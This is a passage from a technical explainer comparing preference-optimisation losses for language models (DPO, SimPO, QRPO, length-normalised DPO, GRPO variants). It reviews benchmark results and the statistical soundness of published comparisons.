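The formula for $Z$ doesn't apply to rewards with only a few values, such as correct or incorrect, but developers can estimate how often each value occurs and compute $Z$ from that. Quantiles also work poorly for such rewards. If the reference policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, a correct answer has quantile $1$ and a wrong one has quantile $1 - p$. At $p = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by only $e^{0.5} \approx 1.6$.

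Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a preference loss without a reference policy, and trained 225 models with each method. All four used the same reward model in the chat experiments. The first four columns give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last gives the average share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems.

| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | Llama 8B, LeetCode |
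|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO had a clear lead only with Llama on UltraFeedback. With Mistral it was about level with SimPO, and on LeetCode it led DPO by 2.5 points, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4. No run sampled from the current policy during training or used GRPO, so the results do not show whether QRPO could replace reinforcement learning.

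REBEL did no better than DPO in most of these tests, although it had beaten iterative DPO on summaries. Matrenok and colleagues ran only REBEL's first iteration, with a fixed reference policy and responses collected beforehand, whereas Gao and colleagues kept sampling from the current policy. Reward differences may therefore help more when the responses come from the current policy.

Fitting to the numerical reward did consistently weaken the link between implicit reward and response length. For the best Llama models on Magpie-Air, the implicit reward rose with length under DPO and SimPO but showed little such trend under REBEL and QRPO. The reward model's designers had trained it not to favour long responses, and Matrenok and colleagues suggest that converting its scores to preference labels discards this correction.

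## Should token log-probabilities be summed or averaged?

DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so its size depends partly on the response's length. To reduce this effect, many developers divide each response's log-probability or log-ratio by the number of tokens. Averaging often works well in practice, but the derivations that connect the loss to a reward and a KL penalty no longer hold. GRPO also divides by length, so it penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones.

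### What the derivations require

The policy gradient, the KL divergence and DPO all use the logarithm of a response's probability, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Averaging them instead gives the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and these geometric means don't form a probability distribution over responses. For example, if a model writes two tokens, each A or B with probability 0.5, each of the four possible responses has probability 0.25, and these probabilities sum to 1. Their geometric means are 0.5 each, which sum to 2, or to 512 if the model writes ten tokens.

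Averaging also changes the policy that the loss aims for. Suppose we divide each log-ratio in DPO by the response's length $|y|$, and training fits the rewards up to a constant $c$ for each prompt. Then

$$\frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x, y) + c, \qquad \pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{|y|\,(r(x, y) + c)/\beta}$$

Averaging the token log-probabilities multiplies the exponent in the optimal policy by $|y|$. Suppose two responses have the same reward, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, with $\beta = 5$ and $r + c = 0.05$. With averaging, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of the shorter response by 2.7 and that of the longer one by 22,000. If $r + c$ is −0.05, it divides them by those factors instead. DPO's optimum has no $|y|$ in the exponent, so it would change both probabilities by the same factor.

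Each response effectively has its own KL coefficient, $\beta/|y|$, which here is 0.05 for the short response and 0.005 for the long one. This is why $\beta$ is commonly around 5 with averaged log-ratios and around 0.1 with summed ones. If all responses had the same length, the averaged loss would be DPO with a smaller $\beta$.

### How length enters a summed margin

Suppose the chosen response has 500 tokens, the rejected response has 100, and training raises the log-ratio of every token by 0.01. The summed margin grows by 5 − 1 = 4, although the policy has learned nothing about which response is better. If the lengths were swapped, the summed margin would shrink by 4. The averaged margin stays the same in both cases.

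*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) averages token log-probabilities in its loss because its dataset includes 447 pairs that differ in style, and a model could have ranked these correctly from length alone if the loss had summed them.

A small difference in length between chosen and rejected responses can lead to a much larger increase in the length of the trained model's answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. In the dialogues, the chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In the summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average, and a smaller $\beta$ made them even longer.

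In DPO, subtracting the reference policy's log-probability removes the effect of response length at the start of training, when the log-ratio is zero for every response. It doesn't prevent later changes from adding up over the tokens. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls the DPO objective inherently length-normalised, but used the averaged loss for six of its models.

### SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced DPO's implicit reward with the average log-probability under the policy alone. Their loss is

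$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

SimPO has no reference policy, so $\beta$ only scales the reward and is not a KL coefficient. The target margin $\gamma$ is how far the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected response's. Unlike IPO's squared loss, SimPO's loss keeps widening the margin after it reaches $\gamma$, but with a gradient that shrinks as the margin grows.

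In the running example, the chosen response A averages −0.357 per token and B averages −0.511, so A now leads, although its sum is lower. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the argument of the logistic function is

$$2 \times (-0.357 + 0.511) - 0.5 = -0.192$$

and the loss is 0.794. This is above $\log 2 = 0.693$ because A's scaled lead of 0.308 is short of the target. To reach the target, A's typical token probability would have to be 1.28 times B's, and it is now 1.17 times.

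DPO can take a similar form, in which the reference policy sets a separate target for each pair:

$$\gamma_{\text{ref}} = \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ this is −0.086 in the example. A can therefore meet DPO's target while still less probable than B, whereas SimPO requires A to have the higher average log-probability.

Meng and colleagues justify averaging partly by arguing that the average log-probability approximates the quantity that guides generation. Beam search compares several partial responses and often does rank them by average log-probability. But chat models usually sample one token at a time, as theirs did on AlpacaEval 2, and sampling doesn't compute an average over the response. They also found, more informatively, that average log-probability misranked almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit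 reward ranked correctly.

A response's average log-probability can also rise with its length. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the two on held-out data. It was 0.82 after training with SimPO's loss on summed log-probabilities, 0.59 after DPO and 0.34 after SimPO. The correlation was also close to 0.34 before preference training, so longer responses already had somewhat higher averages. This can happen when the additional tokens are predictable. For example, adding four tokens with probability 0.95 to response B would lower its sum from −1.022 to −1.227 but raise its average from −0.511 to −0.204, which is higher than A's average.

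### SimPO's results in 2024

The main experiments used 7-billion-parameter Mistral and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. The "base" models had received only supervised fine-tuning on public data before preference training on existing pairs. The "instruct" models were the developers' released chat models, and their preference training used their own responses, ranked by a reward model. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

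| Loss | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| DPO with a length penalty | 17.4 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 41.1 |
| DPO with averaged log-ratios | 21.0 | 21.7 | not tested | not tested |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| SimPO with $\gamma = 0$ | 16.8 | 30.9 | not tested | not tested |
| SimPO with summed log-probabilities | 11.9 | 19.1 | not tested | not tested |

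SimPO beat DPO by 4 to 6 points here and by 1 to 8 points on Arena-Hard. Without averaging, it did worse than DPO on both Mistral models and produced long, repetitive text. Even with averaging, SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were longer than DPO's in three of the four settings, by up to 26%.

The gap narrowed when a stronger reward model ranked the Llama 3 instruct responses used as preference data. SimPO and DPO then had the same uncorrected win rate, 47.5%, but SimPO led by 53.7% to 48.2% after the length correction because its answers were shorter. The best SimPO model, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, reached 72.4%, compared with 67.8% with DPO. In September 2024, the SimPO model ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on responses.

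Chat scores rose, but all four SimPO models scored below their starting points on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, and two also scored below their DPO counterparts. The Llama 3 instruct model fell from 68.7% to 50.7% with SimPO and to 49.8% with DPO. DPO uses a reference policy, so SimPO's lack of one cannot be the only cause. In a separate GSM8K evaluation of the same model, SimPO lowered the score from 78.5% to 57.4% at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ but only to 77.9% at $4 \times 10^{-7}$. However, the AlpacaEval score was also lower at the smaller rate, at 38.8% compared with 53.7%.

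Leaving out the reference policy cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. Developers can get most of this saving with DPO too. For example, the experiments in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) computed all reference log-probabilities once before training, so training didn't need a second model in memory.

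Later comparisons have been less favourable to SimPO. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), SimPO averaged 62.4 over 11 benchmarks, while DPO averaged 63.4 with the same data and starting model.

### Penalising length without averaging

Park and colleagues kept the sum and changed the reward. They subtract $\alpha |y|$ from it in the RLHF objective, then follow DPO's derivation. The optimal policy becomes

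$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \alpha |y|)/\beta}$$

and the loss on a pair with margin $m$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta m + \alpha |y_c| - \alpha |y_r|\big)$$

At $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each extra token multiplies a response's probability by 0.90 before normalisation. The length penalty acts as a separate learning rate for each training pair. The initial gradient weight is 0.05 when the two responses have equal lengths, 0.012 when the chosen response is 200 tokens longer, and 0.088 when it is 200 tokens shorter.

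The penalty brought the average response length close to that of the model before DPO. At equal $\beta$, it did not significantly change the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses, as judged by GPT-4. A large $\beta$ also keeps responses short, but it lowers quality more. At the same average length, models trained with the penalty and a smaller $\beta$ had win rates almost 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher on summaries than models trained with plain DPO at $\beta = 0.5$. The models trained with the penalty were also further from the reference policy, so Park and colleagues concluded that length accounts for only part of the KL divergence. In the SimPO experiments, the penalty shortened AlpacaEval answers in all four settings but changed the corrected win rate by only −0.6 to +2.3 points.

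Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference policy and averages the log-ratios:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The next table applies the four losses to the running example, where A has four tokens and B has two.

| Loss | Value | Weight on each token of A | Weight on each token of B |
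|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.671 | +0.049 | −0.049 |
| DPO with a length penalty, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 0.661 | +0.048 | −0.048 |
| Length-normalised DPO, $\beta = 5$ | 0.380 | +0.395 | −0.791 |
| SimPO, $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.794 | +0.274 | −0.548 |

Summing the log-ratios gives every token a weight of the same size, so the longer response has a larger total weight. Averaging gives both responses the same total weight, so each token in the shorter response has a larger weight than each token in the longer one.

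The effect of averaging on DPO depends on the data. Averaging raised the Mistral base model's win rate by 6 points, almost to SimPO's level, but lowered the instruct model's by 5. Meng and colleagues point out that the base model's dataset had a strong length bias, while the chosen and rejected responses for the instruct model had similar lengths.

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) also reports worse results with averaging. Its method weights each token's log-ratio using attention, then multiplies the weighted average by the response length. Without this multiplication, scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard fell significantly. The paper notes that normalising by length effectively reduces $\beta$, so a comparison at the same $\beta$ changes both the normalisation and the effective $\beta$.

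*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) compared DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO over many hyperparameter settings. Their best runs scored within 0.05 points of each other on average. DPO's scores dropped more sharply between its best run and the top quarter of its runs, so in that study averaging mainly made good settings easier to find.

### Length-normalised DPO in published models

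*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models with 8 billion or more parameters, did much to popularise length-normalised DPO. The developers compared losses on an early version of the model, which had an average benchmark score of 55.7 before preference training.

| Loss | $\beta$ | Learning rate | Passes through the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 55.2 |
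| Length-normalised DPO | 2 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 10 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 15 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1 | 57.3 |

Two SimPO runs scored 51.8 and 52.9, and two PPO runs scored 54.5 and 55.5. The developers concluded that only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting model, but they tried six settings of it and only one of plain DPO. At the same learning rate and number of passes, length-normalised DPO was at most half a point ahead of plain DPO, and at two values of $\beta$ it was well behind. Training for one pass instead of three raised the score of length-normalised DPO by 3.9 points, and plain DPO might have also improved with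 one pass.

Later projects adopted the loss and its settings. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer* describes the loss as the OLMo setting and applies it to OLMo 2 with $\beta = 5$. *When Data is the Algorithm* uses it on models from the Apertus, OLMo 2, SmolLM and Instella families, citing the Tülu recommendation.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports a length bias in its unfiltered preference pairs. In both of its main data sources, the two responses in a fifth of the pairs differed in length by more than roughly 540 to 560 tokens. Controlling length during preference training made the model's answers much shorter but somewhat reduced its performance.

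In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) used length-normalised DPO with $\beta = 5$ to train Violetto, a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model. They chose length normalisation so that the preference signal would favour neither short nor long responses. But the model's average response length rose by between 19% and 59% on seven mathematics benchmarks. With a context limit of 65,536 tokens, accuracy rose on three benchmarks and fell on four. The chosen responses came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so the policy may have learned a longer style of reasoning from the chosen responses. Averaging removes the effect of summing over more tokens, but the policy can still learn to prefer content that takes more tokens to write.

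### Length weighting in reinforcement learning

When the reward applies to the whole response, the policy gradient weights every token by the same advantage, regardless of the response's length. GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* introduced it, averages the loss over the tokens of each response and then over the responses.

Two later methods change the divisor. Dr. GRPO divides every response's summed loss by the same constant, such as the maximum response length, and also drops GRPO's division of the advantage by the standard deviation. DAPO adds up the loss over all tokens and divides by their total number. With $G$ responses, a constant $L$ and advantages $A_i$, the weights on each token of response $i$ are

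$$\text{GRPO: } \frac{A_i}{G\,|y_i|}, \qquad \text{Dr. GRPO: } \frac{A_i}{G\,L}, \qquad \text{DAPO: } \frac{A_i}{\sum_j |y_j|}$$

Suppose a batch contains only two answers, both wrong, with 100 and 1,000 tokens. Each has an advantage of −1, and $L$ is 1,000.

| Method | Each token, 100-token answer | Each token, 1,000-token answer | Whole answer, short and long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.0050 | −0.0005 | −0.50, −0.50 |
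| Dr. GRPO | −0.0005 | −0.0005 | −0.05, −0.50 |
| DAPO | −0.0009 | −0.0009 | −0.09, −0.91 |

Under GRPO, each token of the long answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each token of the short answer gets. When the responses come from the current policy, this is equivalent to using $A_i/|y_i|$ as the reward. The long wrong answer then has a reward of −0.001 and the short one −0.01, so training shifts probability from short wrong answers to long ones. For correct answers, it shifts probability from long ones to short ones. Growth in response length during GRPO training may therefore come partly from the loss rather than from a need for longer reasoning.

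Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, which restores the proportions of the policy gradient. DAPO divides by the total number of sampled tokens, which a single response hardly affects in a large batch. If 256 responses average 1,000 tokens, lengthening one of them from 100 to 1,000 tokens changes the total by 0.35%. However, if a batch's responses are twice as long on average, each token gets half the weight. GSPO also averages over tokens, but it does so inside the importance ratio to reduce variance.

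Prignano and colleagues followed Dr. GRPO in not rescaling the advantages and followed DAPO in dividing by the total number of tokens. They thought that averaging by response and averaging by token both introduce length biases, but they preferred averaging by token. They also avoided a length bias when filling batches. Starting an update as soon as enough groups of responses are complete is faster, but it selects groups that finish early, which tend to contain short responses and easy problems.

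In the first reinforcement learning run, the average response became 35% to 48% shorter on the seven benchmarks. With the 65,536-token limit, accuracy rose on all seven, by 4 to 13 points. Part of this gain came from responses that now fit within the limit. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, accuracy rose by 5.1 points at that limit but fell by 1.9 points at twice that limit.

The last run again divided the loss by the total number of tokens, but responses became 34% to 46% longer and accuracy rose by 1 to 7 points. For this run, Prignano and colleagues roughly doubled the maximum response length in training, from 61,440 to 126,976 tokens, and replaced the group baseline with a learned value function. The divisor therefore did not determine whether responses grew or shrank. The length cap is a more likely cause, because a response that reaches it before giving a final answer earns no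 reward.

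## How much does the choice of loss matter when everything else is held fixed?

Papers that propose a new loss usually report that it beats DPO, but they differ in their models, data and amount of tuning. Two studies from 2026 compared many losses while holding the rest of training fixed. The first found that losses that compare the two responses in a pair beat losses that score each response separately, but only on some tasks. In the second, no variant of DPO was significantly better than the original, but the runs were too few and too variable to rule out useful differences.

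### Eight losses, each tuned separately

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compares four pairwise losses with four pointwise ones. The pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores, are DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO. The pointwise losses are APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO (which also contains a pairwise term) and aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT). ASFT uses the same odds as ORPO but has a separate term for each response, $-\log P_c - \log(1 - P_r)$.

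Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the supervised term that ORPO and ASFT normally include into an earlier stage, so that all eight losses started from the same fine-tuned model. They also multiplied the log-odds in ORPO and ASFT by a coefficient $\beta$, so that every loss had a scale to tune. For most losses they tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. The whole project took about 651 GPU-days.

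The table shows the best result for each loss. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-corrected win rates, the summary scores are win rates against reference summaries with GPT-4o as the judge, and the mathematics scores are average accuracies over six benchmarks.

| Loss | Llama 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3B, summaries | Qwen 7B, mathematics | Qwen 14B, mathematics |
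|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 35.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO (pairwise) | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 91.2 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO (pairwise) | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 91.4 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO (pairwise) | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 91.6 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO (pairwise) | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 90.2 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero (pointwise) | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 92.6 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
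| NCA (pointwise) | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 91.8 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO (pointwise) | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 91.4 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT (pointwise) | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 87.2 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one, and the average gap on AlpacaEval 2 was 5.1 points. The same was true of the ranking on both chat benchmarks with Mistral 7B and on mathematics with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the two groups overlapped on mathematics with the smaller Qwen model. On summaries, all the losses except ASFT scored between 90% and 93%. With 500 test posts, the standard error of each score is about 1.3 points, so the differences among those seven losses could easily be due to chance.

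Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the grouping by calculating how often a random split of the eight losses into two groups of four would produce a gap as large as the real one. There are 70 such splits, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. The test returns this value whenever all four pairwise losses score higher than the other four, however small the gap. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the p-value was 0.014 for all four chat measures. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it was also 0.014 for Arena-Hard, with a gap of only 1.4 points, but 0.057 for the length-corrected AlpacaEval score and 0.443 for MT-Bench, another chat benchmark.

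We can't tell from the p-value whether the order would stay the same after retraining, because each setting in the search was run only once. Averaging the results of each loss's three best settings is a partial check. On the 8-billion-parameter model, these averages were at least 25.7 for every pairwise loss and at most 22.8 for every pointwise loss. The limited range of learning rates is a problem that's harder to dismiss. Three of the four pointwise losses did best at the lowest rate tried, while DPO and IPO did best at the highest, so a wider search could change the gap in either direction.

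### Pairing, scores and tuning

ORPO and ASFT provide the cleanest comparison in the table because they use the same score and logistic function and differ only in whether they compare the responses with each other. On the 8-billion-parameter model, ORPO scored 7.4 points higher on both chat benchmarks.

Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison on mathematics with two other scores, one from AlphaPO, which applies a power function to the average token probability, and one from the forward-KL version of f-DPO. The pairwise form did better with both, by 0.2 and 0.3 points on the smaller Qwen model and by 2.4 and 0.9 points on the larger one.

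They conclude that the score matters much less than the pairing. This holds for the log-ratio and the odds ratio, since DPO and ORPO performed about equally well. But on the larger Qwen model, the pairwise forward-KL loss scored 28.4, which was 4.4 points below DPO and lower than all four pointwise losses in the table. The average gap between pairwise and pointwise losses on that model was only 1.5 points, so a poor choice of score can lower the result more than giving up the pairing does.

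Tuning and the training procedure also had large effects. With only UltraFeedback data, ORPO scored 14.8 on AlpacaEval in its original one-stage form and 24.1 when it followed a separate supervised stage. Tuning $\beta$ instead of leaving it at 1 added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT on the 8-billion-parameter model. On summaries, it raised ASFT's win rate by 43 points, to within 6 points of the best loss.

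Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of supervised data for the 8-billion-parameter model. With about 10% of the data, or some 20,000 conversations, most losses reached at least 95% of their score with all the data. Pairwise losses generally scored higher than pointwise losses when the share exceeded 5%, but the ranking was less consistent below that. At 3%, ASFT beat the other pointwise losses and also ORPO and SimPO.

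### Does prompt bias explain the gap?

Unlike pairwise losses, pointwise losses depend on the overall level of a prompt's scores. Gorbatovski and colleagues call the average score of a prompt's responses the prompt's bias, and argue that a model trained with a pointwise loss uses some of its capacity to remove this bias.

For a correctly ordered pair with scores of 3 and 1, the logistic pairwise loss pushes the scores by +0.12 and −0.12, which sum to zero. The pointwise version pushes them by +0.05 and −0.73, so most of the update lowers the level of the scores instead of improving the order. If the model has little spare capacity, this may leave less of it for pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

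According to this account, the two groups should perform alike on easy tasks, where the model has capacity for both jobs, and on very hard ones, where no loss works well. Pairwise losses should do better on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with a network of one to eight hidden units. The network had to score a response from two numbers, one representing the prompt and the other the response's quality. In the biased version, they added 0.9 to the quality of both responses for half of the prompts.

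Without the bias, all losses ordered the test pairs equally well. With the bias, the results of pairwise and pointwise losses overlapped at one hidden unit, pairwise losses ordered the pairs better at three, and the two groups' results converged above four. The pointwise losses also removed more of the variation between prompts.

The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but the experiment's design favours the pairwise losses. A network that outputs the quality number unchanged orders every pair correctly, while a pointwise loss also requires it to learn which prompts had 0.9 added. It is less clear whether language models face a similar trade-off. In the 8-billion-parameter model, scores varied more between prompts after pairwise training, as the account predicts, but the results for the 3-billion-parameter models were mixed.

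The difficulty argument is also hard to test, because the researchers classed the tasks as easy or hard after seeing the results. Scores near 91% on summaries and near 11% on chat leave little room for any two losses to differ, whatever the reason. A measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on these scores would make the argument testable.

### Twenty variants of DPO

For *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) ran about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The main test was GSM8K, and the preference pairs came from the models' own answers to GSM8K training problems. Li worked alone with about 235 GPU-hours and did not tune each loss. All methods used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and the 20 variants used what Li describes as their published default settings.

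Each variant had five runs with different random seeds on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows some of the results.

| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| Hinge | 49.9 | 2.4 | +0.1 | 0.94 |
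| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Testing 19 variants against DPO at the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce about one false positive if all the losses performed equally. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.0026. Only SimPO's deficit relative to DPO was significant at that threshold. Li concludes that developers can safely use DPO and estimates the effect of the loss function at about 1 point.

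### Why a non-significant difference is not equality

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if two losses were equally good. A high p-value can mean that the losses are equally good or that the experiment was too noisy to tell. The confidence interval distinguishes these cases because it gives the range of differences compatible with the data.

The hinge loss had almost the same mean as DPO, but the reported standard deviations imply a 95% interval for the difference of about −3.3 to +3.5 points, so the two could still differ by 3 points. For ORPO, the interval is about +1.3 to +6.9 points. Widening it to match the Bonferroni correction gives about −2 to +10, which includes both no advantage and a very large one.

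Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point. That can't be right if DPO's standard deviation is 2.3. At the corrected threshold, the difference would have to be between 7 and 8 points for five seeds to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

To show that two losses are practically equal, researchers have to choose a margin in advance, such as ±1 point, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. This would take about 90 runs of each loss if the standard deviation across runs is 2.3 points, but fewer than ten if it is 0.6.

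A software error that Li discovered during the project makes it unclear which of these figures describes DPO here. The training code did not pass the random seed to the component that orders the data, so runs with different seeds were identical. After Li fixed this and retrained five methods with three seeds each, DPO averaged 49.1 with a standard deviation of 0.6. In the 20-variant experiment, however, 12 variants each still had exactly the same final loss across all five seeds. The evaluation used deterministic decoding, so identical models should give identical answers, yet the results list a nonzero standard deviation for every variant.

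The conclusion depends on this discrepancy. If DPO's true standard deviation were 0.6, ORPO's lead of 4.1 points would easily pass the corrected test. The repaired runs also suggest that IPO has a real advantage on this task. Its three scores ranged from 52.0 to 52.5, while DPO's ranged from 48.2 to 49.6.

### SimPO's rise from last to first

The next table gives GSM8K accuracy at each model size. The strict score requires the answer in a set format, while the flexible score accepts other formats.

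| Method | 0.5B, strict | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | not reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not tested | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

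SimPO has the lowest strict score on the three smaller models and the highest on the largest, which has 7 billion parameters. Li attributes the reversal to model size. But DPO has the highest flexible score on the largest model, and SimPO ranks fourth of five. SimPO is also the only method whose strict score on that model exceeds its flexible score. Li interprets this as good formatting, but a model that keeps writing after its formatted answer could produce the same pattern.

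Li's settings for SimPO probably explain much of its poor result on the smaller models. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and a target margin $\gamma$ of 0.5, so the ratio $\gamma/\beta$ was 5. SimPO's designers recommend 0.5, according to Gorbatovski and colleagues. At Li's ratio, the chosen response reaches the target only when its typical token probability is $e^5 = 148$ times that of the rejected response, compared with 1.65 times at the recommended ratio. Because no probability exceeds one, reaching the target at Li's ratio requires the rejected response's typical token probability to be below 0.7%.

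The gradient therefore hardly weakens as the model learns to favor the preferred response. If that response's average log-probability goes from equal to the rejected response's to 1 above it, the logistic factor in SimPO's gradient weight falls only from 0.62 to 0.60. In the DPO experiments, models degenerated when the weight was similarly constant. In the tuned comparison, SimPO's best $\beta$ was between 0.5 and 2 on chat and summaries and 20 on mathematics.

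Li trained the 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters, whereas the main runs on smaller models updated every parameter. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li also used it at 3 billion parameters and found almost no difference from full training. But format errors largely determine the scores at that size. The starting model scored 10.7% on the strict measure and 62.9% on the flexible one. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO raised the strict score, while the flexible score fell to between 41% and 44% for all three methods with reported results. These runs therefore provide little evidence about how LoRA affects mathematical ability. Full training at 7 billion parameters would have tested the explanation directly, but Li lacked the resources for it. Because of the seeding error, each 7-billion-parameter result is also effectively a single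 run.

Li found much smaller differences outside GSM8K. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods scored between 26.5% and 27.0% on the harder MATH benchmark, and averages on three general reasoning benchmarks stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model. These results don't show that the losses are interchangeable, since training barely changed the general benchmark scores with any of them.

Li also tested three reinforcement learning losses at 1.5 billion parameters. GRPO with token-level ratios reached 58.0% on GSM8K, the best result at that size, while GSPO reached 39.6% and CISPO only 5.2%. CISPO's runs clipped 73–85% of the ratios and produced undefined KL values. MiniMax had used CISPO to train a large model successfully, so the low score seems more likely to come from unsuitable settings or a coding error than from a flaw in the loss.

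### Near-identical pairs

The choice of loss mattered much more in a medical task that Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied while developing PVminerLLM2. The model reads messages from patients and lists the topics they raise, giving a code, a sub-code and the relevant words for each. The researchers made each rejected response by taking the correct list and replacing a label, removing an entry or adding a false one, so the two responses in a pair were almost the same.

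A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with several losses, using three seeds for each. The scores are F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the model finds.

| Method | Codes | Sub-codes | Relevant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 77.0 | 72.0 | 84.8 |
| IPO | 54.5 | 48.3 | 68.0 |
| Cal-DPO | 66.8 | 65.8 | 82.9 |
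| DPO | 70.2 | 64.4 | 83.3 |
| DPO-Positive | 72.4 | 69.1 | 84.9 |
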